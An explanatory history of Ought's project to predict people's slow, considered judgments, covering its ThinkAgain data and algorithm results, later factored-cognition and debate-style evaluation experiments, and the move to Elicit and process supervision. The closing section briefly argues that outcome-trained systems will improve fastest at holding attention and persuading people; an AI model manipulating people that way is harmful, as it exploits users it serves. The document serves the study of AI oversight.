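Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for the probability that user u assigns to question q at time t, and ĥ(q, u, t) for an algorithm's prediction of that probability. Here q includes the question's wording and details such as the speaker's name, and t is 0 for a fast judgment, 1 for a medium one and 2 for a slow one.

The algorithm trains on judgments of all three kinds, but its score depends only on slow judgments that the researchers have held back. If T is the set of held-back pairs of question and user, the algorithm must minimise

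(1/|T|) × Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²,

where the sum runs over all the pairs in T. This is a mean squared error, like the one that the players were trying to minimise, but with a different target. If a statement is true and Alice's slow judgment is 60%, an algorithm that predicts 60% has an error of zero. One that predicts 100% has an error of 0.16, even though it is right about the statement.

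The formula scores a single number for each prediction, so it does not measure the algorithm's uncertainty. Suppose an algorithm gives equal chances to Alice answering 45% or 95%, and is certain that Bob will answer 70%. Its best prediction is 70% for both, so the score does not reflect the difference in uncertainty. One of the main aims of the project was a system that could recognise its own uncertainty, but the results table measures only how close the predictions were.

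In the collected data, every fast judgment came with a slow one. To imitate a cheaper dataset, the researchers hid some of the slower judgments from the algorithms, which they called masking. There were three levels:

- With no masking, the algorithms trained on all the slow judgments in the training set.
- With light masking, 60% of the question-user pairs lost their medium and slow judgments, and another 30% lost only the slow one, so 10% kept all three.
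- With heavy masking, 90% of the pairs lost both and 7% lost only the slow one, so 3% kept all three.

A full set of three Fermi judgments would take 255 seconds if everyone used all the time available. Heavy masking reduces the average to about 26 seconds per pair, and reduces the Politifact average from 480 seconds to about 50. It therefore imitates a dataset that takes roughly a tenth as long to collect.

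For the held-back pairs, the researchers also removed some of the person's earlier answers from the training data. If an algorithm had to predict Alice's slow judgment of a question, they always removed her medium judgment of it, and with 80% probability they removed her fast one too. When both were missing, the algorithm had to rely on other people's judgments of the question and Alice's judgments of other questions. This made the test harder than the one in Evans's slides, where a person's quick guess was part of the input. It also means that the results provide less evidence than one might expect about the project's basic idea, that someone's first guess helps to predict their final answer.

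### The algorithms

Most of the algorithms came from collaborative filtering. Film ratings form a grid with a row for each film and a column for each customer, and the algorithm predicts the missing ratings. Slow-judgment data have a third dimension, time. To fit them into a grid, the researchers treated each person at each time as a separate customer. Alice after 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes became two unrelated customers, and the algorithm had no information that one came before the other.

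They ran two standard methods on this grid. Nearest neighbours predicts a person's answer from the answers of people who responded similarly to the same questions. This requires people to have answered some of the same questions, which was uncommon in ThinkAgain. If the app chose questions at random, two volunteers who each answered five Fermi questions would have a question in common only about 1% of the time. The other method, singular value decomposition (SVD), is a form of matrix factorization that gives each question and each person a short list of numbers. To predict a person's answer to a question, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It adjusts the lists until the predictions fit the known answers, then uses them to predict the missing ones.

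Neural collaborative filtering also learns a list of numbers for each question and each person, but feeds the lists into a neural network that outputs a judgment for each of the three times. The team expected this to do well because it represents both questions and people and keeps the three times in order. A second version required the judgments to change linearly over time.

The hierarchical Bayesian linear regression was simpler. It pooled everyone's judgments of a question and fitted a line showing how they changed over time. Suppose people gave a statement 55% on average after the first period and 65% after the second. The line reaches 75% at the third, so the model would predict a slow judgment of about 75% for everyone. Its inputs included which question each judgment was about, but not the question's wording or the user's identity.

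Two other predictors had access to the correct answers, which a real system would not have. The first, Clairvoyant, predicted that every user would give the right answer with complete confidence. The second, Clairvoyant Mean, made one prediction for all true statements and another for all false ones, based on how people usually respond to each kind.

### What the algorithms achieved

The table gives the mean squared error for the main predictors, with lower figures being better.

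| Predictor | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy masking | Politifact, no masking | Politifact, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
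| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Without masking, hierarchical regression did best on both tasks. Compared with always guessing 50%, it cut the error by 29% on Fermi, from 0.138 to 0.098, and by 10% on Politifact, from 0.137 to 0.123. The square root of the error is roughly the typical miss in percentage points, which fell from about 37 to 31 on Fermi and from 37 to 35 on Politifact. A machine that misses a person's answer by 35 points cannot replace that person's judgment. It is hard to say how much better any algorithm could have done, because the table has no estimate of the lowest possible error. If people's answers vary a lot at random, even a perfect model of their thinking would make large errors.

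The winning method also gave everyone the same prediction on a question, even though the project set out to predict what a particular person would conclude. Evans and colleagues took the method's success as a sign that algorithms would struggle to improve their predictions by modelling questions and users, and as further evidence of faults in the dataset. The method was also of no use on a question that nobody had answered, because it had no judgments to fit a line to.

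The masking results were more encouraging. On Fermi, when heavy masking removed nearly all the slow judgments, hierarchical regression kept 60% of its improvement over always guessing 50%, and SVD kept 72%. On Politifact, they kept 71% and 77%. As the researchers had hoped, these two methods retained most of their benefit with data that would cost about a tenth as much, although nearest neighbours lost most of its advantage on both tasks. The result would mean more if the original improvement had been larger and if fast and slow judgments had differed more, since fast labels can easily replace slow ones when the two are nearly the same. The main study also did not repeat the pilot's fixed-budget comparison, and nobody tested how much it would help to spend the savings on collecting answers to many more questions.

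Small differences in the table are probably due to chance. SVD's error on Fermi was 0.113 with light masking and 0.112 with heavy masking, even though heavy masking left it with less information. Neural collaborative filtering also did slightly better on Politifact with heavy masking than with none. The table is therefore not enough to establish whether hierarchical regression is better than SVD.

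The poor performance of the neural methods is clearer. On Fermi, neural collaborative filtering barely improved on guessing 50%, and the straight-line version did worse than guessing once masking removed some of the slow judgments. The team attributed this partly to the difficulty of separating real differences between users from noise. Later work suggests that the method was also a poor choice for a small dataset. *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited* (Rendle, Krichene and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiments that had made the neural approach popular. For each user, a system had to find one held-back item among 100 random ones. On film data, well-tuned matrix factorization placed the item in its top ten for 72.9% of users, compared with 70.9% for the neural method. On Pinterest data, it did so for 89.0% of users, compared with 87.8%.

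Rendle and colleagues explain that a neural network can in principle learn to multiply two lists of numbers and add up the products, but must be large and have a lot of data to do so accurately. Matrix factorization has that operation built in. This helps explain why SVD beat the neural method on ThinkAgain's data. It is probably not the only reason, because the neural method was only slightly worse on films and images but learned almost nothing on Fermi.

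The two clairvoyant models show how much knowing the correct answer would have helped in predicting people's judgments. Clairvoyant did far worse than guessing 50%, because people are often unsure. If someone gives a true statement 65%, Clairvoyant's prediction of 100% misses by 35 points, while a guess of 50% misses by 15.

Clairvoyant Mean corrected for this and did much better. Its results on Fermi imply that people gave true statements an average probability of about two-thirds and false ones about one-third, assuming that the two averages were equally far from 50%. On Politifact, its error was 0.112, compared with 0.123 for the best real algorithm, so knowing whether a politician's statement was true helped more than all the human judgments available to the algorithms. On Fermi without masking, hierarchical regression did better, with an error of 0.098 compared with Clairvoyant Mean's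 0.111. This is probably because other people's answers show how hard a question is as well as which way people lean, while the truth alone does not distinguish a statement that nearly everyone recognises as true from one that surprises them.

Knowing the correct answers was also far from enough to predict people's judgments. Clairvoyant Mean removed only about a fifth of the error of always guessing 50%. The rest came from differences between questions, differences between people and noise, none of which it modeled. A better predictor would need to estimate both the correct answer and how likely people are to find it in a few minutes.

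Evans and colleagues concluded that a language model that could reason well enough to predict the correct answers could improve the results. They tried several language models available at the time, but with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models tended to learn quirks of the training examples instead of patterns that applied to new ones. Much stronger language models have since made it possible to test the idea properly.

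## Why the project stopped in 2018

Evans and colleagues blamed their disappointing results mainly on the ThinkAgain data. They had wanted a large, clean dataset in which fast judgments partly predict slow ones, people differ in predictable ways, and some questions are clearly harder than others. The data had only the last of these properties, and there were too few questions for an algorithm to learn what made some of them hard.

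### What was wrong with the data

Players' fast and slow judgments were too similar. Players who were confident at the first deadline were less likely to change their answers, while those who started at 50% tended to become more confident in one direction or the other. Slow judgments were more accurate on average, but the team had hoped for a bigger difference. If Alice says 90% after 15 seconds and 95% after four minutes, an algorithm can predict her second answer by copying her first and be off by only five points, without learning anything about how people deliberate.

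The team's remedy was a task that needs more thought and research, and on which a little more work gives a slightly better answer. If extra work is unlikely to help, people won't do it unless someone pays them a lot. In real fact-checking, answers don't always improve so gradually. Someone checking Romney's claim could spend an hour collecting budget figures and change their answer only when they decide whether to adjust for inflation.

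Differences in skill between players were also hard to tell from luck. The researchers grouped players by their accuracy on a random half of the Fermi data, then compared the groups on the other half, where any differences in skill should show up again. They could not rule out that the best two-thirds of players were all equally skilled, even after excluding anyone with fewer than six judgments.

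The players may still have differed in skill, but most of them answered too few questions to tell. A player who always gives 80% to their preferred answer and is right 80% of the time has an average squared error of 0.16 in the long run. A weaker player who says 70% and is right 70% of the time averages 0.21. Over five questions, the median number per player, the better player has a one-in-three chance of getting everything right and averaging 0.04, and a one-in-five chance of making two mistakes and averaging 0.28. Each player would have to answer about 150 questions for the gap between them to be twice the typical effect of luck.

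The answers also contained little information. Players chose from 20 probabilities, and they answered many easy questions with 95–100% confidence and many hard ones with 50–55%. When a statement was true, slow judgments generally fell between 60% and 100%, so a prediction of 80% would rarely miss by more than 20 points, and an algorithm could gain little by learning about individual players.

Evans and colleagues proposed collecting many more answers per person and reducing noise with practice questions, clearer wording and more engaging tasks. Participants could also give richer answers, such as a number, a choice among many categories or a written review, though these would be harder to predict. They also suggested asking about things other than objective facts. For example, a blogger reviewing a non-fiction book considers both whether the facts are right and whether they learned anything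 from it.

The team had already tried a task of this kind, the ThinkAgain game in which researchers rated machine-learning papers. The ratings had no correct answers to be scored against, so Ought promised these players recommendations for other papers instead of feedback on their accuracy. The team abandoned the task for lack of volunteers, though they still thought some version of it would be worth doing. It would have suited the project well, because two researchers can disagree about how useful a paper is without either being wrong.

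The algorithms also failed to learn much from the questions themselves. Players were confidently right about many questions, unsure about others and confidently wrong about some. Predicting which questions people will find hard requires a good grasp of language and broad knowledge of the world, and each task had fewer than 2,500 questions to learn from.

The obvious fix was to collect millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments. A single 30-second judgment on each of a million questions would take about 8,300 hours, or four years of one person's full-time work. That is affordable, but the researchers admitted that they did not know how well this approach would work for predicting slow judgments. They also suggested choosing a task that language models already did well, such as recognising whether a text is positive or negative (sentiment analysis). Most readers can do that at a glance,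 though, so fast and slow judgments would probably be even more alike.

Applying all these remedies at once would be hard. Making 150 slow judgments at an hour each would take every participant nearly four weeks of full-time work. Replacing most of the slow judgments with fast ones would save time, but it would reveal differences between people only if people who guess well are also good at research.

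Evans and colleagues also suggested recording the steps people take while deliberating, either by asking them to write out their reasoning or by logging their web searches. This would have brought the project closer to factored cognition, which Ought was already pursuing.

### The post-mortem

When Ought put the project on hold in July 2018, it also described a test of how far the algorithms fell short of human performance. Two team members, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, used the judgments in the training set to predict players' slow judgments by hand. They found the task very hard and did about as well as simple models. Ought took this as some evidence that the data held no interesting patterns that people could easily notice but algorithms could not.

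If Carey and McGrath had easily beaten the models, the obvious problem would have been the algorithms. They did not, which makes it more likely that the problem was the data. But only two people took part, and a better algorithm might still have found patterns that neither of them could see.

Ought concluded that the team had put in a lot of work for relatively little scientific gain. Stuhlmüller alone had spent about 400 hours on the project, or ten weeks of full-time work, while Ought was still trying to hire its first full-time engineers and a chief operating officer. Carey surveyed the rest of the team about what had gone wrong. For its next academic collaboration, Ought planned to spend more time explaining to new members what the project's goals were and how it fitted into the larger plan, and to review each month whether to continue, change course or cancel. These changes suggest that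 some collaborators had been unsure what the work was for, and that the team had gone too long without asking whether it was still worthwhile.

Ought still thought the underlying problem was important, but it chose to wait for data from factored cognition itself, because a key long-term goal had always been to help automate the small steps of thinking that people perform there. The Fermi and Politifact tasks were only substitutes for those steps, and a method that worked on the tasks might not work on the steps. For example, a model might learn that people are overconfident about politicians they dislike, but that would not help it predict how someone splits up a difficult question.

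### What happened to the planned return

Ought does not appear to have gone back to predicting slow judgments. At the end of 2018, it reported that it was not actively working on any machine-learning projects. It had run about 100 participant-hours of factored cognition experiments, but it was still learning how to run them and expected to move only gradually toward the kind of training data the project was waiting for.

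In July 2019, Evans and colleagues, now including William Saunders of the University of Toronto, proposed three projects on iterated distillation and amplification and hoped other researchers would take them up.

The first applied the method to high-school mathematics. To find the slope of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2, a student can expand f to 3x³ + x² − 2x, differentiate it to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and substitute x = 1 to get 9. A model would learn to split problems like this and solve the parts. On an existing collection of such problems, the best ordinary network got 76% right when the test questions resembled its training questions, but only 50% when they contained quantities outside the range it had trained on. The researchers hoped splitting the problems would help most with these unfamiliar cases.

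In the second project, a network would learn from the internal steps of computer programs, such as those that sort lists, and then predict a program's result in one step. The researchers expected errors, especially on inputs unlike those in training. A well-calibrated network would give low confidence to answers that were likely to be wrong, and could then go through the full sequence of steps instead.

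The third project, on "adaptive computation", came closest to the old agenda. For each problem, a system runs a neural network once to get a quick answer, then decides whether to run a slower process that uses the same network many times. Suppose a wrong answer costs $1, the slow process costs 10 cents, and the slow process is right 95% of the time. If the quick answer has a 60% chance of being right, running the slow process avoids 35 cents of expected losses, which is more than it costs. At 90%, it avoids only 5 cents, which is less than it costs. The decision therefore depends on calibration, because a system whose network reports 90% confidence when it is right only 60% of the time would skip a check worth making.

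Ought had wanted calibration from slow-judgment prediction too, but here the slow process is a machine rather than a person deliberating, so slow answers take computing time instead of hours of human work. In the forum discussion of *Machine Learning Projects on IDA*, a commenter asked whether the agenda included imitating the basic operations of human thought, as opposed to training a model to predict directly what a person would produce after ten minutes' work. The slow-judgment project had attempted direct prediction, whereas all three proposals relied on breaking problems into steps.

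Ought returned to estimation questions in 2019, but to predict how people break them down rather than what they conclude. *What we do and why* (2019) describes how Ought trained GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, on questions such as how many cells there are in an adult frog of a very small species. For that question, the model had to learn to divide the volume of the frog by the volume of a cell. Its steps matched those of human participants 15% of the time. A similar system that split up factual questions and searched Google for the parts answered about 30% correctly. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach was promising.

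The researchers also estimated how much data such models would need. Earlier work had found that halving a model's error on a given task takes a fixed multiple of the data. If that multiple is ten, cutting the error to a quarter takes a hundred times as much data. Ought used such estimates, made from small samples, to choose a format for its questions. A similar estimate before ThinkAgain might have shown that 2,500 questions were too few.

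When Ought later announced $3.8 million in donations, it still had the slow-judgment project's goal of helping people find the answers they would give if they had more time to think. But it now planned to do this by delegating parts of the reasoning to machines and finding ways for people to evaluate the results.

### Reactions from outside

The project seems to have attracted little attention from other researchers. Ought's public repository of data and code has just ten stars on GitHub. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, a January 2020 survey that links to more than 300 articles, explains iterated amplification without mentioning slow-judgment prediction, and describes factored cognition as an open question. The omission is only weak evidence of neglect, because the survey mainly covers work from 2019.

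*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), a slide deck about the 2018 report, gives a more direct assessment. The presenter was probably an outsider, since the slides refer to the team as "they". The subtitle is a joke about how to "spend a million dollars cleverly and get no conference paper out of it". There is no evidence that the project cost that much, and the only grant acknowledged in the report was for less than a quarter of that. But the presenter's estimate of the cost of labels was serious. A careful judgment of a technical lecture might take two hours of an expert's time and cost $100, so a million dollars would buy 10,000 judgments.

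The presenter listed the inability to identify really good judges as a limitation. This affects the budget as well as prediction, because a team that can't tell who its best judges are can't spend its money on their judgments. Another limitation was that the task consisted of true-or-false questions and involved no reinforcement learning.

### Why nobody built a better dataset

The project most likely stopped because the data were poor and Ought preferred to spend its time on factored cognition. Evans and colleagues, FHI and Ought all pointed to problems with the dataset at the time, and the attempt to predict judgments by hand supports this. But a bad dataset doesn't explain why the team never made another, since they had just published a list of ways to improve it. Money was probably not the obstacle. Open Philanthropy had given Ought a large grant two months earlier, and Ought described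 itself as short of talent and was not actively seeking donations.

Before the report came out, Ought had already shifted its attention to factored cognition, which Stuhlmüller called its "current main project" in talks in April and May 2018. Evans, by then on Ought's board, was one of his collaborators on it. When Ought began looking for a research engineer, it placed some emphasis on experience in machine learning or web development, but it later decided that a broad background in computer science and software engineering mattered most. That background was better suited to building software for splitting up questions than to training predictors. The timing and the hiring both suggest that slow-judgment prediction was a poor fit for Ought, though nobody there said so outright.

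There is also direct evidence that the project depended on amplification, because Ought gave this as its reason for waiting. Ought was waiting for relevant data rather than proof that amplification works, but the two were hard to separate in practice, since useful data would arrive only once people could reliably answer questions in small pieces. By then, the problem might also have changed, because working amplification would make slow human labels much less of a bottleneck.

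Weak language models were an obstacle, but there is less evidence that they caused the decline. Evans and colleagues acknowledged at the end of their report that progress might be difficult "today", and in October 2019 Ought still thought machine learning was not advanced enough for open-ended reasoning. But Ought did not give this as its reason for stopping in 2018. Carey and McGrath understood language far better than any model of the time and still did no better than simple algorithms, so a better grasp of the questions' wording would probably not have fixed the problem with the ThinkAgain data. A model that could work out the correct answers might have helped more, at least on Politifact, where Clairvoyant Mean had beaten every real algorithm.

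## From whole judgments to small steps

Ought expected its factored cognition project to supply better data for predicting slow judgments. Both projects studied people thinking hard about a question, but ThinkAgain recorded a player's probabilities at three moments and nothing in between, so a model could learn only which judgments tend to follow which questions. In factored cognition, people write down their reasoning in steps small enough for someone else to do, check or eventually automate.

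In talks in spring 2018, Ought's Stuhlmüller described the basic unit, which he called a workspace. It holds one question, a scratchpad and any information that came with the question. The person using it can take notes, ask a subquestion or reply. Each subquestion opens a new workspace for a different person, who knows nothing about the original problem beyond what is in the subquestion. If nobody spends more than about 15 minutes in a workspace, nobody can build up an understanding of the problem that isn't written down.

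Take Romney's claim that he "actually cut" state government. A ThinkAgain player would have given three probabilities. Workspaces might instead contain these steps:

1. Which budgets should count as Romney's? Compare fiscal 2002 with fiscal 2007.
2. How much did spending change between those years? It rose about 24%.
3. How much did it change after adjustment for inflation? It fell about 0.3%.
4. Which of the two figures does "actually cut" refer to? The unadjusted one, because Romney did not qualify his claim.
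5. Given all this, is the claim true? No.

The people doing steps 2 and 3 don't need to know what the numbers are for. Another checker might choose the adjusted figure at step 4 and call the claim barely true. If the checkers write down their steps, a supervisor can see that they disagreed at step 4, which the two verdicts alone wouldn't show.

Stuhlmüller set fact-checking politicians as one challenge for the method. People seem to weigh evidence by adjusting an impression they can't fully put into words, and he wanted to know whether a group could do as well with every consideration written out. Another challenge was an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a student normally solves with concepts learned over weeks. Workspaces can in principle carry out any computation, but it was unclear whether people working in short turns could find the right steps.

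A model trained on such records can learn to imitate single steps, predicting which subquestion a person would ask next, or it can learn to go directly from the first question to the final answer. Ought hoped its work on calibration would help with the first approach by showing which steps a model should leave to people. The second approach is slow-judgment prediction, except that the judgment comes from a group of workers instead of one person.

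### Mosaic and Relay

Ought first tried the method with people, using two web apps. The first, Mosaic, organised work as a tree of questions and subquestions. In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI alignment) and similar organisations. In all but one session, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

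Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes needed at least 1 to 2 hours when split up, about twelve times as long, so the groups finished only a few. At that ratio, a five-hour judgment, which had already seemed too expensive to collect, would take 60 hours.

Ought decided that the 90-second limit made people frantic and that it would be better to limit how much text they could read and write, to perhaps 400 characters each. It also added "oracles", participants with full information who directly answered the subquestions that would reveal least about whether splitting works. Stuhlmüller hesitated to draw conclusions but said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

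The second app, Relay, did not require subquestions. One person worked on a programming puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to the next. 98 people signed up, made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved 4. The attempts took about 47 hours, or roughly 70 minutes per problem. A player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem, but the comparison is rough because the time was spread unevenly.

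Some players spent their whole turn reading what others had written. On one problem, a mistake in a single line of code survived a chain of 41 people, none of whom had time to understand the program well enough to find it. Players did better when the previous person had left them a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Most of the players were new to the game, and practised teams might have done much better.

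### From answering questions to checking answers

In March 2019, Ought switched from having participants break up tasks to having them break up the evaluation of other people's work. It called the two approaches factored generation and factored evaluation. A participant in factored generation might have to list all the nouns in a sentence, while one in factored evaluation would decide whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to that task.

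One reason for the change was that any interesting task broke into a very large tree of small pieces. Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku. And if experts or machines can already produce good answers, there is little point in rebuilding their abilities from small steps. Finally, when a model can't copy a human demonstration exactly, training it requires a way to tell which of its imperfect attempts is better, and the demonstration alone doesn't provide one.

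In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what the author of an album review on the music site Pitchfork thought of the album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it offered different answers. One was honest and the other tried to mislead the judge. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question started another contest, in which a new judge chose between the experts' replies in the same way. The experts could lie about anything except what the review said and where it said it.

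By October 2019, more than 60 participants were spending over 150 hours a week on these experiments. The Mosaic and Relay sessions of late 2018 had taken about 100 hours in total. But Ought had not yet shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer, and the trees were still too large. For one tree, 22 people worked through 42 subquestions and 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching a verdict. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and concede the rest.

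Ought had also hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played. Instead, players found tricks that suited the rules and Pitchfork reviews but were unlikely to work elsewhere. Ought's employees therefore took over designing strategies and planned to test them first on trees with one layer.

The change of method also changed what a model could learn from the data. A slow judgment is a conclusion a person reaches themselves, while factored evaluation records which of two proposed conclusions a person prefers. Reward models, which predict how people would rate an output, are usually trained on preferences like these.

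### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought published its next experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, in January 2020. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, with no more than a 10% chance of being the other. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, from subclaims supported by quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

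Each judge looked at one step, without seeing the review, and estimated how likely the claim or subclaim was to be true given the evidence shown. If the judges found any step unlikely, the method classified the whole claim as false. Ought analysed 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The full versions had about four steps each, with at least four judges per step. Ought collected 2,722 judgments across the full arguments and shorter versions of them.

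Judges who saw only the claim could not tell true from false. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and they guessed correctly on 20 of 51. The arguments helped. When set to avoid accepting false claims, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

That setting is one of many ways to combine several people's estimates of a step. The table shows four of them for the full arguments. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

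| Estimate used for each step | Minimum to pass | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

With so few judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate, so the best rule was close to giving every judge a veto. Using the median was barely better than calling every claim false, which would have been right 51% of the time. Ought chose the settings after seeing the results, so scores on new claims would probably be lower.

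The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about individual steps. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim was rejected as widely. For most steps, judges on average gave the claim a more than 50% chance of being true, even when the expert thought it false. Ought had expected combining judgments to smooth out occasional mistakes, but the judges shared a tendency to believe what they read.

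Some of the mistakes came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but he or she meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, partly because one character had graduated from college. But the clues were scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters of it.

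Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted. In eight cases, the judges had not noticed that evidence was missing. The second expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and missing evidence can't be quoted. Ought proposed allowing rebuttals in the expert's own words, along with larger trees and simpler steps.

The study provides little evidence that splitting an argument further makes it easier to judge. Accuracy was 69% for the full arguments and 65% for versions with a single step, a difference that could easily be chance. Some judges of the full arguments also saw more text. The experts were Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose and had been told to choose claims that suited short arguments.

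### When machines do the splitting

Ought meant to replace its participants with language models over time. Its GPT-2 system for factual questions was an early attempt. The questions came from a collection called Complex Web Questions. For example, to find which school attended by the physicist Ernest Rutherford was founded most recently, the system had to list his schools, look up their founding dates and compare them.

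Researchers still use these questions but no longer need people to label the steps. In *OpCredit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer them by searching a database of facts. A step earned credit if attempts that included it succeeded more often than other attempts that had reached the same point, or if it brought the search closer to the known answer. This worked better than rewarding only the final result. But someone has to know the right answer in advance, and for considered judgments, getting that answer takes the most effort.

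Splitting a task can be extremely reliable when the steps are clear. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs that takes just over a million moves with 20 disks. Their system asked language models for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer led by a set number of votes. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the researchers' formula gives about a one-in-three chance of a million perfect moves with a lead of three votes, and about a 99% chance with a lead of four.

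The researchers defined the steps beforehand, and voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. Neither condition held at Ought, where staff had to invent the steps and judges tended to believe false claims. If most people make the same mistake, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to get the most votes.

Machines have also had difficulty finding good steps. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-5.4 could delegate parts of the work when answering questions about long documents, but did so only sporadically and sometimes passed on the original question unchanged. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model to choose useful subtasks. More recent models may need less help.

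Splitting a question may make the answer worse even when the splitting is done well. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single models with teams on questions that require several linked facts. Given the same amount of thinking, the single models did better, even than a team design in which every worker could see the original question and the full plan, which is more context than Ought's participants had. Splitting might still be worthwhile if it makes the work easier to check.

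### Whether the training data ever arrived

Evans (2020) shared the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and described them as a way to learn whether amplification and related approaches were viable. About three years later, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment, asked in a comment whether this had been the final update. Dai thought the results were inconclusive and had seen none of the promised follow-ups. Dai also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. Nobody had replied to the comment as of September 2025.

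In a public question-and-answer session (*AMA*) in August 2022, Ought said that when an experiment failed, the team could not tell whether splitting a task into small steps didn't work or they had picked the wrong task. They had considered essays, exam questions, film reviews and forecasts, and choosing among them felt about as hard as designing the method. The findings seemed "brittle", so Ought preferred to study reasoning in a product with real users. Ought was unsure whether anyone was still researching factored cognition outside that product, though it named a few interested researchers elsewhere. The experiments with human participants had therefore ended without settling whether splitting works.

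Ought's experiments had not produced the data needed to predict slow judgments, either. The 2019 contests took many more hours than the 2018 sessions, but Ought was using them to improve a set-up that changed from week to week.

The 2020 study came closest. Ought released all the judgments with the judges' written explanations, the kind of record Evans and colleagues had wanted in 2018. The judges' estimates could serve as fast judgments, and the estimates of experts who had read the whole review could serve as slow ones. But the full arguments had only 207 steps, and the study collected about a tenth as many judgments as ThinkAgain, which was already too small. The experts' estimates were also a poor substitute for slow judgments, because the experts had invented the main claims to be clearly true or clearly false and so knew the answers before anyone had deliberated.

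## Elicit and the case for supervising the process

After its last contests with human judges, Ought looked for a real task that machines could take over gradually. It chose judgmental forecasting, in which people estimate the chances of future events by reasoning about them, usually because there is too little data for a statistical model. In October 2020, Ought (2020) described forecasting as a way to test delegating thinking to machines more generally. Machines would probably need unproven methods such as factored cognition to beat human forecasters.

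### From a forecasting tool to a company

The first version of Elicit was a tool for these forecasters. Someone might enter a 20% chance that a company sells fewer than 1,000 cars next year and a 10% chance that it sells more than 3,000, and Elicit would draw a probability curve that fitted both beliefs. Users could also record how their beliefs changed over time. Ought hoped to automate more and more of this reasoning, using each forecaster's feedback to keep it in line with how that person wanted to think. This plan was still close to the slow-judgment project, which had set out to model individuals.

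Ought soon found that a lack of good research and reasoning limited many forecasts, and that better forecasting software could not supply it. According to Ought's *Elicit*, a 2022 post about its progress and plans, the team spent 2021 building Elicit into an assistant for researchers. Ought's *Updates* records that in 2022 Ought also released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a programming tool for chaining language-model calls, and a tutorial on factored cognition. One of Ought's test problems was to determine whether a medical trial had used a placebo. A program asked a model this question about one paragraph at a time, and a developer could open any call to see the model's input and output.

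In September 2023, Ought sold its intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), also called Elicit. Evans and Christiano, who had done much to shape the slow-judgment project, were two of the three directors who approved the sale. Ought kept a stake in the company and may resume its own work if Elicit makes money for its investors (Ought, 2023). Elicit raised $9 million from a group led by the venture fund Fifty Years and reported more than 200,000 users a month, up from about 10,000 a year earlier. In February 2025, the company raised another $22 million to expand beyond universities.

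Elicit now searches 138 million papers and 545,000 clinical trials. Since August 2026, its main product has been the Research Agent, which also searches patents, regulatory databases, the web and customers' own files, and turns what it finds into reports, tables and slides. In September, Elicit added scheduled tasks, such as a weekly search for new evidence on a topic (Elicit, 2026). Many of the customers it describes work in the pharmaceutical industry.

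### The argument against supervising outcomes

Ought set out the reasoning behind Elicit in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (April 2022). Outcome supervision means judging a system by its final results and adjusting all of its parts to improve those results. Process supervision means judging each step by whether it was the right thing to do.

Ought (2022) used DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example of outcome supervision. Training adjusts all of MuZero's networks together to win games, so the network that seems to model how the game proceeds need not represent it in a way anyone would recognise. Ought's example of trust in a process was the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers could expect it to work before seeing it unfold in space, because they understood each module and the plan for deploying it.

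Ought argues for supervising the process because some results are slow or impossible to collect, such as whether a policy worked over 30 years. Whether a video kept someone watching for 30 minutes is easy to measure, so systems trained on results will improve faster at holding people's attention and persuading them than at long-term planning or AI policy. If someone can break a long task into short steps that make sense on their own, people can demonstrate and correct the steps without waiting for the result.

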